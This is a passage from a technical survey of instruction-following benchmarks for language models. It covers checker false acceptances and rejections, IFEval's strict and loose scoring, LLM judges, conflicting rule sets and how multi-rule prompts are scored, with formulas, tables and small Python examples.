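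All three models removed some flaws and added others in more than half of the questions. Repairing a bad question may be harder than writing a new one, because the original limits what the model can change. BenchMarker's judges also make mistakes, so some of the new flaws may be false positives. Still, the results suggest that models may break a rule even when the prompt names it, especially when fixing one flaw can cause another. For instance, lengthening the distractors to match the correct answer may make them less plausible.

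Rules about duplicates appear to be easier to follow. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026), GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote about 1,000 SAT-style maths questions, which were scored on 24 criteria. The questions scored consistently well on fluency, clear options and the absence of duplicates, but fell short of official SAT questions on depth and difficulty calibration. However, the same two models were also the judges, and they gave their own questions higher average scores than the official ones. A one-line duplicate check in code would be better evidence, at least for identical options.

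A finished dataset may not show how often a model broke the rules. *KNIGHT* (Amanlou, Shafiee Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-4o-mini to write a stem, one key and three distractors. It then uses the same model to check each question against five criteria, including distinct options and a single correct answer, and discards any question that fails one. The remaining questions show how well the whole system works. To measure the model's compliance, a benchmark would have to score the drafts before this filter.

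*Generation and Assessment of Multiple-Choice Questions from Video Transcripts* (Arif, Asthana and Collins-Thompson, 2024) reports how common the flaws were in 1,850 questions that GPT-4 wrote from lecture transcripts. Automated checks flagged 18% of the questions because the correct option was the longest, 15% for absolute terms and 10% for "none of the above", but almost none for "all of the above". The study did not test whether GPT-4 obeyed a rule against these flaws.

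If the last figure is right, "all of the above" is too rare at baseline for a ban on it to be a useful test. But the true rate may be higher, because Arif and colleagues built their checks on the 2023 script, which had found only one of eight such options.

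## When the checker is wrong

In a false acceptance, the checker passes an output that breaks the rule. For example, a script that finds only one of eight banned "all of the above" options passes the other seven questions. In a false rejection, the checker fails an output that follows the rule, for example because a required phrase contains a curly apostrophe. Papers usually call these errors false positives and false negatives, respectively. False acceptances raise a model's score, and false rejections lower it.

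The size of the effect depends on how often the model follows the rule. Suppose it does so in a share $c$ of its outputs, and the checker wrongly rejects a share $r$ of those and wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the rest. The measured score is then

$$m = c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,a.$$

If $r$ and $a$ are both 5%, a model that follows the rule 90% of the time scores 86%, and one that follows it 20% of the time scores 23%. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 63. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors and uses an equivalent formula, which multiplies differences by $1-r-a$, here 0.9.

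The two models keep their order in this example because the checker has the same error rates for both. But many errors depend on formatting, and models format their answers differently. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, found that 49 of 94 failing verdicts on rules about structure were wrong. For instance, the checker had not counted the elements of a JSON array as items. Yuan corrected the checker and rescored the same answers to 329 Chinese prompts. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters went from 141 fully compliant answers to 170, overtaking a model with 3 billion parameters, which went from 160 to 167.

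Yuan mainly studied a program for repairing answers that break a rule. For one model, the program added 81 compliant answers under the old checker but only 54 under the corrected one. The corrected checker no longer counted punctuation towards length, but the repair program still did. After Yuan made the two consistent and generated new answers, the gain rose to 75.

### Strict and loose accuracy

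Zhou and colleagues expected false rejections when they built IFEval. In their example, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model writes "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*". The asterisks are Markdown for bold type, but a simple string match fails the email. IFEval therefore reports a loose score next to the strict one, using three clean-ups:

1. Remove the asterisks that Markdown uses for bold and italics.
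2. Remove the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:".
3. Remove the last line, which may be a closing remark such as "Hope it helps."

The code tries every combination of the three, including none of them, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the response. Strict scoring checks only the raw response $y$. Loose scoring passes a rule $i$ if any version $T_t(y)$ passes:

$$\text{strict}(y,i) = \text{check}(y,i), \qquad \text{loose}(y,i) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} \text{check}(T_t(y),i),$$

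where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0.

In 2023, GPT-4 had a prompt-level accuracy of 76.89% under strict scoring and 79.30% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 46.95%. Across 541 prompts, loose scoring passed 13 more responses from GPT-4 and 21 more from PaLM 2 S, but these counts don't show how many of those responses deserved to pass.

The clean-ups can also cause false acceptances, where a response passes despite breaking a rule. Zhou and colleagues warn that a response over its word limit may pass once the code removes the first line. A response that mentions a banned word only in its last line can also pass if the code removes that line.

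Another problem is that the formula lets each rule pass on a different version of the reply. Suppose a reply must have at most 50 words and end with "Now it's your turn." A model writes 52 words, with a one-word title on the first line and the phrase on its own last line. The raw reply ends with the phrase but is over the limit. Without its last line, the reply has 48 words and meets the limit but lacks the phrase. Loose scoring counts both rules as followed, although no version follows both.

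The choice of score can change how models rank. In tests reported in *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), Conifer-7B beat Crab-7B on strict prompt-level accuracy, 48.1% to 47.3%, but Crab-7B led on loose accuracy, 57.1% to 52.3%.

For JSON, removing the first and last lines also strips the code fences that models often put around an object. This is a reasonable correction if the prompt just asks for JSON. If the prompt says "Return only a JSON object", the fences arguably break the rule, so a pass under the loose check is a false acceptance.

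A benchmark can instead clean each response once and run every checker on the same text. Vasileva asks models to put the answer between tags, strips bold, italics and headings, and then scores only what is inside the tags. Introductions and closing remarks outside the tags don't affect the score. If the tags are missing, the program scores the full response, so any introduction counts towards the word limit. Twelve of 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini Pro used them only 47% of the time.

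### Fuzzing a checker

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find its bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed checkers for JSON tool calls, in which a model names a tool and supplies its arguments. The calls came from three toy tasks: scheduling an event, sending an email and searching. A program produced faulty versions in eight ways:

- leaving out a field
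- adding a field
- naming the wrong tool
- giving a wrong argument value
- giving a value that makes no sense
- repeating a field
- breaking the JSON syntax
- embedding the JSON in other text

Ray ran 500 faulty calls through a deliberately weak checker that tested only whether the required fields were present, then added one check at a time.

| Check added | What it catches | Faulty calls still accepted |
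|---|---|---|
| Required fields (the starting point) | A call with no recipient | 437 (87.4%) |
| Tool name | A search instead of an email | 374 (74.8%) |
| Argument values | An email to the wrong person | 187 (37.4%) |
| No extra fields | A field that nobody asked for | 124 (24.8%) |
| No duplicate fields | Two recipients under the same field name | 62 (12.4%) |
| Nothing but one JSON object | A call in the middle of a sentence | 0 (0%) |

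The last two checks deal with faults that parsing can hide. When a field appears twice, a typical parser keeps only one value, so later checks can't detect the duplicate. The weaker checkers also used a regular expression to extract the JSON from any surrounding text, which made an embedded call look like a proper one.

The percentages depend on the mix of test cases. Each drop is close to a multiple of 62.5, or one eighth of 500, which suggests that the program made about the same number of each of eight kinds of fault. Checking argument values had the largest effect, but that may be because it covered three of the eight kinds. The results don't show which checks matter most for the mistakes models make, or how often checkers in actual use accept faulty calls.

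All 500 calls were faulty, so the test couldn't measure false rejections. A checker that rejected everything would also have reached 0%. Ray also ran 80 of the faulty calls through jsonschema, a widely used validator. It accepted none of them, but only because it couldn't parse any of the strings, and Ray does not count this as a success.

The short checker for the photosynthesis request also misses duplicate fields. Python's `json.loads` keeps the last value, so this output would pass the ban on "light":

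```json
{
  "stem": "Which of the following needs light?",
  "stem": "Which of the following gases does photosynthesis consume?",
  "options": ["Carbon dioxide", "Oxygen", "Nitrogen", "Helium"],
  "answer": "Carbon dioxide"
}
```

A small addition makes the parser reject repeated fields. The last line also rejects extra fields, which is fair only if the prompt forbids them.

```python
def unique_fields(pairs):
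    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("duplicate field")
    return dict(pairs)

q = json.loads(output, object_pairs_hook=unique_fields)
set(q) == {"stem", "options", "answer"}
```

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Most benchmarks that test their checkers report how often the checker agrees with people. LexInstructEval's engine agreed with people in 97% of 500 cases and disagreed in 15. Ren and colleagues don't say how many of these disagreements were false rejections and how many were false acceptances, or whether they involved the same few rules. Fifteen errors spread over many rules and models would hardly matter, but if most of them affected one model, that many errors could reverse the order of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which were only 1.7 points apart on the benchmark.

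*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, tested its checker on 100 cases against a person who judged them without seeing the checker's verdicts. The two agreed on 92. The other eight were all false rejections by the checker, so 17% of its 47 failing verdicts were wrong. At that rate, correcting the errors would raise the score of a model that the checker fails 10% of the time by about 1.7 points, which fits *CAPITU*'s estimate of one to two points for most models.

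*CAPITU* concludes that its scores are lower bounds because a human reviewer overturned none of the 53 passing verdicts, but 53 cases are too few to be sure. If a checker makes no errors in $n$ cases, its true error rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), which is nearly 6% here.

False rejections also dominate when checkers compare an answer with a reference. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on maths problems in which a rule-based checker had a false-rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances. An LLM judge wrongly accepted 33.6% and wrongly rejected 16.2%. But tests for computer programs mostly err by accepting faulty ones, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. In a quiz benchmark, a checker that requires an exact phrase would tend to reject too much, while one that only counts the options would tend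 to accept too much.

A false rejection looks just like a mistake by the model. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair or rebuild old software and found 28 defects in their own checkers. They had at first blamed the model for all but one. Twenty-four of the defects were false rejections and two were false acceptances, but false acceptances may be undercounted because researchers usually have no reason to look for a bug when a run passes.

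In one of the false acceptances, the checker relied on a number that the agent's program reported about itself, so a program could pass by always reporting zero. A quiz checker would make the same mistake if it read a field called "number_of_options" instead of counting the options in the list.

### Rules that code can't check alone

In free text, code can't always find the passage a rule applies to, such as the introduction of an essay without headings. Other rules combine form and meaning. For "put every adjective of feeling in bold", code can list the bold words but can't identify which adjectives express a feeling.

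*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, checks its rules in three ways. Code checks some directly, a language model judges others alone, and for the rest a model extracts the relevant content before code checks it. For the rule that adjectives of feeling must be in bold, a model could list those adjectives and code could test whether each one is in bold. If the model leaves out an adjective that isn't in bold, the result is a false acceptance. If it lists a word that doesn't express a feeling, the result may be a false rejection.

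Extraction can also go wrong when the model has to copy text. Su and colleagues' hybrid of code and LLM judgement wrongly accepted 23 texts. In every case, GPT-4.1 had altered the text while passing it to the checker, and the altered version followed the rules. A program can avoid this by giving the checker the original output. *Meeseeks* (2025) notes that copying is also slow for essays of several thousand words, and uses code to help with extraction.

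Su and colleagues also tested other ways of using GPT-4.1 on the same set of texts.

| Method | False acceptances (of 429) | False rejections (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with two examples | 347 | 2 |
| Automatically optimized prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Three roles that debate the verdict | 117 | 60 |
| Single rules, all judged by the model | 81 | 49 |
| Single rules, with code for countable ones | 23 | 18 |

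The optimized prompt removed most false acceptances but caused many more false rejections. Splitting the request and adding code produced the fewest total errors. Of the 18 remaining false rejections, 12 came from the model's judgements of tone or topic.

The hybrid needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the plain prompt. The model put at least one rule in the wrong category for 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it treated topics as countable and wrote code that searched for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education.

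Peng and colleagues' method, VerIF, avoids much of this by fixing the division in advance. Code checks length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judges everything else. They tested it on pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the one that followed the instruction better. (The test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues.)

| Method | Pairs that differ on a length, format or keyword rule | Pairs that differ on style or content | All pairs |
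|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Code did worse on style than guessing, which would get half of the pairs right. This is presumably because the test counted ties as mistakes and code usually gave both responses the same score. The combination was best overall but still chose correctly in fewer than 60% of pairs.

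*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a model learn the checkers from outputs labelled as right or wrong. The model writes a few short Python functions, then revises them over 20 rounds after studying their false acceptances and false rejections. On Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, the final F1 scores ranged from 39.5% with GPT-5.4 mini to 81.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The labels came from the benchmark's own evaluator, so the learned checkers would copy its errors. A language model still extracts the values that the functions test, so the verdicts don't depend on code alone.

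VerIF's division suits a quiz benchmark best of the three. The designers write the rules themselves, so they already know which ones code can check and don't need a model to sort them or write the checkers.

### How reliable LLM judges are

Every hybrid relies on a model to judge whether some rules were followed. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how good that judgement is, using 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Existing checking scripts supplied the correct verdicts where available, and trained annotators supplied the rest. The judge models then decided whether each response followed each rule, and their verdicts determined how they ranked the responses to the same instruction.

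The table gives F1 scores for recognizing rules that a response followed and rules that it broke. It also gives the rank correlation with the correct order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Judge | F1, followed rules | F1, broken rules | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
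| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.609 would mean that Gemini put about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 88% for people. The responses followed 74.6% of the rules, so a judge that passed everything would get an F1 score of about 0.85 in the first column, which makes the high scores there less impressive. The second column is more informative and shows that most judges missed or misidentified many violations. The strongest judges in the study date from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

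Judges were generally better at rules about numbers and format than at rules about style or the situation described in the prompt. Code can check most numbers and formats, so there is least need for judges on the rules where they are most reliable.

Some settings made the judges more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a correlation of 0.395 when it checked one rule at a time and 0.288 when it compared whole responses. GLM-4.6 reached 0.422 with its reasoning mode and 0.284 without it. Taking the majority vote of seven judgments per case raised its correlation to 0.484. Responses from stronger models were harder to judge, so a judge that works well today may become less accurate as the tested models improve.

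### Testing a new checker

A checker for a new rule needs testing, like other software. A designer can start with an output that clearly passes and change one thing at a time. The cases below use the longer photosynthesis request, which bans "light" as a separate word and asks for four non-empty options.

| Change to a correct quiz question | Expected verdict | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
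| None | Pass | The checker rejects everything |
| Fields in a different order | Pass | It compares raw text |
| "sunlight" in the stem | Pass | It searches for substrings |
| Labels "A." to "D." on the options | Pass | It ignores a permission in the prompt |
| An empty object | Fail | It crashes, or skips the output |
| Five options | Fail | It tests only for a minimum |
| Four options, one of them only a space | Fail | It counts blank strings |
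| "LIGHT" as an option | Fail | It is case-sensitive |
| The string "ABCD" instead of a list | Fail | It measures length without checking the type |
| "light-dependent" in the stem | Undecided | The prompt is unclear |

The known passes and failures catch gross errors in the checker, and the near misses show where its boundary between pass and fail lies. Harmless changes, such as a different field order, also test for the false rejections that Ray's study couldn't measure. If the designers can't agree on a verdict, as with "light-dependent", they need to change the prompt before they change the code.

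The designer should work out the expected verdicts by hand. Liu and colleagues had copied some reference answers from their reference program, so a test against that program could not reveal its mistakes. They also recommend solving each task by the method in its instructions, to confirm that it can be passed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* describes an IFEval prompt that this would have caught. The prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the checker for that rule supported only the letters a to z.

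Invented cases can't cover everything models write, so people also need to label a sample of real outputs. The audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) is a good example. It used 200 cases, with one output expected to be valid and one invalid for each task. Two annotators labelled them blind and agreed on 96%, and their disagreements were resolved to produce the final labels. The checker made two false acceptances and two false rejections, a rate of 2% for each.

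A random sample of a strong model's outputs would contain few failures, so it helps to sample the checker's passes and fails separately. If $e_p$ is the share of passes that people overturn and $e_f$ the share of fails, a model with a measured score of $m$ has an estimated true score of

$$\hat{c} = m\,(1-e_p) + (1-m)\,e_f.$$

For example, if a model scores 90% and people overturn 2% of its passes and 18% of its fails, the corrected estimate is still 90%. The errors cancel out for this model but may not for another, so the sample people review should include outputs from every model the benchmark compares.

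The checker for each rule also needs to be tested on enough outputs. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) audited 19 checkers on 15 to 31 outputs each, and 18 of them matched the human labels every time. The other, which looked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 outputs. Even a perfect result on 15 outputs still allows a true error rate of up to about 18%.

Designers should keep testing the checker after the benchmark is in use. Liu and colleagues found several defects because different models had failed in exactly the same way. The IFEval-FC rule that four models never passed is worth checking for the same reason. Shared failures can also be real, so designers should read the outputs before changing any verdicts. If the checker is wrong, they can correct it and rescore the saved outputs, as *Instruction Stacking Collapse* did after one checker had counted a code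 fence as a title.

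## Several rules at once and how they are scored

No model can get full marks on a prompt whose rules contradict each other. A set of rules is satisfiable if at least one output can meet all of them. "Avoid the letter 'e'" and "include the word 'telephone'" are not satisfiable together, because "telephone" contains an "e". Three rules can also conflict even when any two of them can be met together. For example, a response can't have exactly 50 words, six sentences, and at least ten words in every sentence, because six such sentences need at least 60 words. A program that compares rules in pairs would miss this conflict.

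Quiz requests can go wrong in the same way. A stem of at most three words can't begin with "Which of the following". If every option must be a single word, "Carbon dioxide" can't be the answer.

### How CSE screens combinations

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), has 36 types of rule and puts between one and twelve of them in each prompt. A program draws a random set of types, chooses their parameters and tests the set for known conflicts. If it finds one, it discards the set and draws again. It always blocks nine pairs of types, such as a rule that requires numbers in digits and one that forbids digits. Another 14 tests depend on the parameters, including one that rejects a letter ban if the letter occurs in a required word.

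The description of this program also mentions a rule, not in the final list of 36, that required the whole response to be one JSON object. That rule was incompatible with 12 others, mostly because their checkers look for sentences and a JSON object has none.

The program rejects about 32% of sets of four rules, 82% of sets of eight and 98% of sets of twelve. About 24 million sets of twelve remain, but they are not a random sample of all sets. A rule that fixes the number of sentences conflicts with many others, while a ban on one word conflicts with few. Prompts with many rules therefore probably contain a smaller share of the rules that conflict with many others.

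Vasileva measured each rule's difficulty by how often models passed it alone, and found no significant difference between the rules in short prompts and those in long ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because rules that are equally hard alone may differ in how well they combine with others.

A list of known conflicts also can't prove that the remaining sets of rules can be satisfied. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, kept a task only if a strong model met every rule in at least one of eight attempts. If the checkers are right, a successful attempt proves that the rules can be met together. But this filter also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for that model. It may also favour that model, since Claude Opus 4.6 generated 235 of the 1,245 tasks with checkable rules and was one of the models tested. For a small quiz benchmark,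 the designers could write one valid question by hand for each set of rules to show that the set can be satisfied.

### From one rule to twelve

Vasileva gave 4,527 prompts to 15 models and collected 369,753 verdicts on single rules. For each number of rules *k*, CSE reports instruction-level accuracy (single rules) and prompt-level accuracy (whole prompts). The two accuracies are the same when a prompt has one rule.

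| Rules in the prompt | Single rules passed | Whole prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 29.2% | 1.4% |

The pass rate for single rules closely follows

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each added rule leaves 92.2% of the previous rate. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The curve for whole prompts is much steeper and loses about 31% of its value with each added rule.

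Much of that difference comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows each of five independent rules 95% of the time, it follows all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Both fitted curves fall smoothly, although Vasileva calls the decline a phase transition. Whole-prompt accuracy first fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5 and at six for Claude Opus 4.7, but at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. The paper's conclusion that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules therefore describes only the best models.

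The order of the rules made almost no difference in CSE, which shuffles them in every prompt. By contrast, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used up to 20 rules and found that most models followed the early ones more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better on the later ones. CSE's result appears to combine all models, so opposite tendencies could have cancelled out.

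### Why 5.7% and not 0.1%

Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent and concluded that whole-prompt accuracy is roughly the product of the single-rule rates. But at a single-rule rate of 40.7%, that product is 0.08% for eight rules, and the models got 5.7% of the eight-rule prompts entirely right, more than 70 times as many.

The average hides large differences between models. Suppose one model passes 80% of single rules and another passes 20%. Raising their 50% average to the eighth power gives an estimated pass rate of 0.4% on eight-rule prompts. Calculated separately, the first model would get 16.8% of those prompts right and the second almost none, for an average of 8.4%.

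Repeating the calculation with the actual rates of the 15 models, which range from 12.1% to 80.2% at eight rules, gives 1.5% instead of 0.08%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of the 1.5%.

Differences in difficulty between rules can widen the gap in the same way, but only if easy rules tend to appear in the same prompts. If the rules were drawn purely at random, the many prompts in which one hard rule causes a failure would cancel the gain from prompts full of easy rules. CSE's draws aren't purely random, because the conflict screen restricts which rules can appear together.

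The rest of the gap means that successes and failures cluster within responses. Vasileva measured an average correlation of only 0.067 between failures on two rules, but weak correlations add up over eight rules. If every pair has that correlation, a simple model raises the expected 1.5% to about 2.7%. Some pairs are much more strongly correlated. A response with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that depends on that number, and failures on two such rules had a correlation of 0.501.

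Multiplying the pass rates of individual rules predicts accuracy better when done for one model at a time. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave older models up to ten compatible rules. When they multiplied the pass rates for rules given alone, the result missed the true accuracy on ten-rule prompts by 34 points on average. With pass rates measured on ten-rule prompts, the error was only 2 points. Each rule therefore fails more often when others are present, but the failures are otherwise close to independent.

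*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which reviews this and similar studies, reports that GPT-4o followed 94% of rules that appeared alone and 85% of rules in prompts with ten. The model got 21% of the ten-rule prompts entirely right, close to the 20% expected if it followed each rule independently 85% of the time. When GPT-4o checked these responses in place of code, it passed 66% of them, so an LLM judge would have hidden most of the decline.

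### Missing tags, cut-off answers and refusals

Some models lost marks in CSE because of a limit on output length, which has little to do with the number of rules. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning in the response. Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed 16,384 and came second, up from tenth with the smaller limit. In a later trial with a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's whole-prompt accuracy first fell below 50% at five rules instead of three.

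Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek also often left out the answer tags, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Kimi K2.6 omitted them in 33% of its responses and DeepSeek in 27%. Without the tags, a response can fail several rules at once because its reasoning repeats a banned word or adds sentences. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable prompts were refusals.

DeepSeek's overall score is 22.4% both for single rules and for whole prompts, which Vasileva attributes to missing tags. Weighting probably also contributes, because a twelve-rule prompt counts twelve times in the first score but only once in the second.

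For these models, the measured decline reflects output limits, formatting and refusals as well as the difficulty of combining rules. GPT-5.5's decline is better evidence of that difficulty because the model usually included the tags and refused less often. It followed 98.4% of individual rules when there was one rule and 53.0% when there were twelve.

### Word rules and structural rules

When a prompt has several rules, pass rates drop much more for some rules than for others. The table compares how often models passed each rule when it was the only one in the prompt with how often they passed it across prompts of all lengths.

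| Rule | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Describe given objects and relations in JSON | 93% | 68% |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Structural rules, such as those on sentences and paragraphs, lost about twice as much of their original pass rate per added rule as rules about words and letters. Vasileva argues that structural rules are fragile because a model must keep track of them throughout the response, whereas it only has to include a required word once.

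To measure this, Vasileva subtracted each rule's pass rate from its average partial credit, which rewards near misses. A large difference means models understood the rule but didn't follow it exactly, and rules with large differences did decline faster. This is weaker support than it seems, because a rule that declines quickly has a lower average pass rate, which itself makes the difference larger.

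Scores on structural rules may also fall faster because other rules restrict the same text. A required word fits almost anywhere, but a target of five sentences has to be met along with every rule about their length, order or first letters. Kutomanov objects to the whole method because even compatible rules narrow the set of correct responses. A falling score may therefore reflect a limit of the model or a harder task, and the data don't show which.

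Kutomanov therefore used rules that can't affect each other. The model received a meaningless text and a list of words to replace, each with its own substitute. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, could follow about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Replacing words is much simpler than writing an essay, but the result suggests that the number of rules isn't the main problem when each rule applies to a separate part of the text.

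*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with more realistic tasks and newer models. Its prompts ask for a document with several sections, and most rules apply to only one section. Adding rules to other sections hardly affected the section being scored. That section's score changed by about 0.4% per step for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.5% for GPT-5.5, though the small GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%.

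This is encouraging for JSON, where rules on the stem and the options rarely restrict the same text. But separating the rules doesn't make every format easy. Mao and Chen's nested rules were hard for GPT-5.5 even though each applied to a single field.

### Prompts that no one can satisfy

CSE also includes 444 prompts whose rules provably can't all be satisfied, to show which rule a model gives up. When a letter ban conflicted with required words, models kept the words in 73–100% of cases and obeyed the ban in at most 7%. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers to be written in digits, models nearly always obeyed the ban. Adding up to six compatible rules to the conflict between the letter ban and the required words didn't change the pattern.

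CSE gives no credit for pointing out that a request is impossible, though that may be the most useful response. *ConInstruct* (2025) covers this by sorting responses to conflicting rules according to whether the model answers without comment, asks the user to clarify or resolves the conflict itself.

Vasileva concludes that the checkers are airtight because no response passed every rule of an impossible prompt. But this test, like Ray's test on faulty calls, can only reveal false acceptances, and a false acceptance goes unnoticed if the response fails another rule.

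The checkers did make mistakes. An audit of an earlier version with 30 rules found that 5,733 of 55,962 failing verdicts (10.2%) were questionable, and most of these were false rejections. Most of the errors came from Markdown or, more often, from remarks such as "I avoided the letter 'j'", which itself contains the letter. Vasileva therefore introduced the answer tags and removed the formatting before scoring. A later audit led to further corrections, but one known fault remained in the checker for ordered lists and accounted for about 27% of the failures sampled for that rule.

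The checker probably also accepted some responses that it should have rejected. Of the responses that passed the rule requiring a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% used empty blocks, even though blocks must not be empty according to the checker's published description.

### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tried three ways to help models follow more rules, with three models for each.

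In the first, the models had to write a plan before answering. A control group of prompts had the same output limit but didn't ask for a plan. Planning made almost no difference. Each added rule left 95.2% of the single-rule pass rate with a plan and 94.8% without one.

In the second, each model had to check and revise its own response. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 11.5 points in whole-prompt accuracy and GPT-5.5 gained 3.7, while Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing.

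The third gave a model five attempts and counted a prompt as passed if any attempt followed every rule. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, at least one of five succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5.$$

If success on each of five tries were independent, a model that gets a third of prompts right on one try would get about 87% right at least once, a gain of more than 50 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points. The five responses were nearly always different, but models tended to fail the same prompts again.

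Retrying is practical for quiz software, which can run the checkers after each attempt and keep the first question that passes. In a benchmark, a score from five attempts isn't comparable with a score from one.

### Results on newer models

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, all checked by code. The table shows how often a response followed every rule.

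| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 got 93.8% of Eliav's ten-rule prompts entirely right, whereas GPT-5.5 was below 50% at seven rules in CSE. Most of the difference probably comes from the rules, although Claude Sonnet 5 is also newer. Five of Eliav's rules are the same in every prompt, including a range for the word count and a fixed closing sentence. The rest each require or forbid a word, which is the kind of rule that models followed most reliably in CSE. Even the open-weight Qwen model did well with ten rules.

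A small drop in how reliably a model follows each rule is enough to produce the decline in scores as rules are added. If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's scores would correspond to following each rule 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% of the time with 40.

Models fail with far fewer rules when the rules are harder. Xu and colleagues took their checkable rules from Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench and used only one to three per conversation. The best of their 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed every rule in 48.4% of tasks. With three rules, most models' pass rates were about a third of their single-rule rates. If failures were independent, a model that passed 41% of single-rule tasks would pass only about 7% of three-rule tasks (0.41³), a sixth of its single-rule rate. The actual rates were probably higher partly because the filter had removed the sets of three rules that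 the strong model couldn't satisfy. Conversation length, which ranged from four to ten turns, had no detectable effect.

The number of rules a model can follow therefore depends on what the rules require and how much they interfere with each other.

### All-or-nothing, average and partial credit

Suppose a benchmark has two quiz requests. The model follows the only rule in the first and three of the nine rules in the second.

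| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | One of two prompts fully right | 50% |
| Average per prompt | (100% + 33%) ÷ 2 | 67% |
| Average over all rules | Four of ten rules | 40% |

All of these scores are valid, but a paper that reports only "average accuracy" could mean either of the last two. IFEval's instruction-level accuracy pools the rules from all prompts. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models on several rules at once, calculates accuracy for each prompt and then averages across prompts.

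An all-or-nothing score depends heavily on the number of rules, so 77% on five-rule prompts and 95% on single-rule prompts may reflect the same reliability on each rule. Benchmarks should report this score separately for each number of rules.

Scoring a response by the share of rules it follows shows progress that an all-or-nothing score would miss. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues use this share as the reward in training, even though they note that a response with one broken rule is often unusable. Their method compares several responses to the same prompt. If all of them broke at least one rule, an all-or-nothing reward would give each a zero, and the model couldn't learn which followed the most rules.

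Partial credit goes further and rewards near misses on a single rule. In CSE, a response with 48 words instead of the required 50 gets about 0.96. Such credit can make a model look much more reliable than it is. On the rule that no word may appear twice, responses averaged 78.6% credit, but only 28.4% passed. Benchmark designers also have to choose the formula, and one might give 0.75 to a quiz question with five options instead of four, even though an app with room for four can't use the question.

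Goldstein and colleagues mark each rule as pass or fail, then weight the results, with 10% for the document's outline and 90% for everything else. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on prompts with rules for separate sections, though this is not the share of its documents that were free of errors. It averaged 0.71 on prompts where every rule applied to the whole document. The two sets of prompts aren't directly comparable, and a language model judges some of the rules in both.

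### Sampling error

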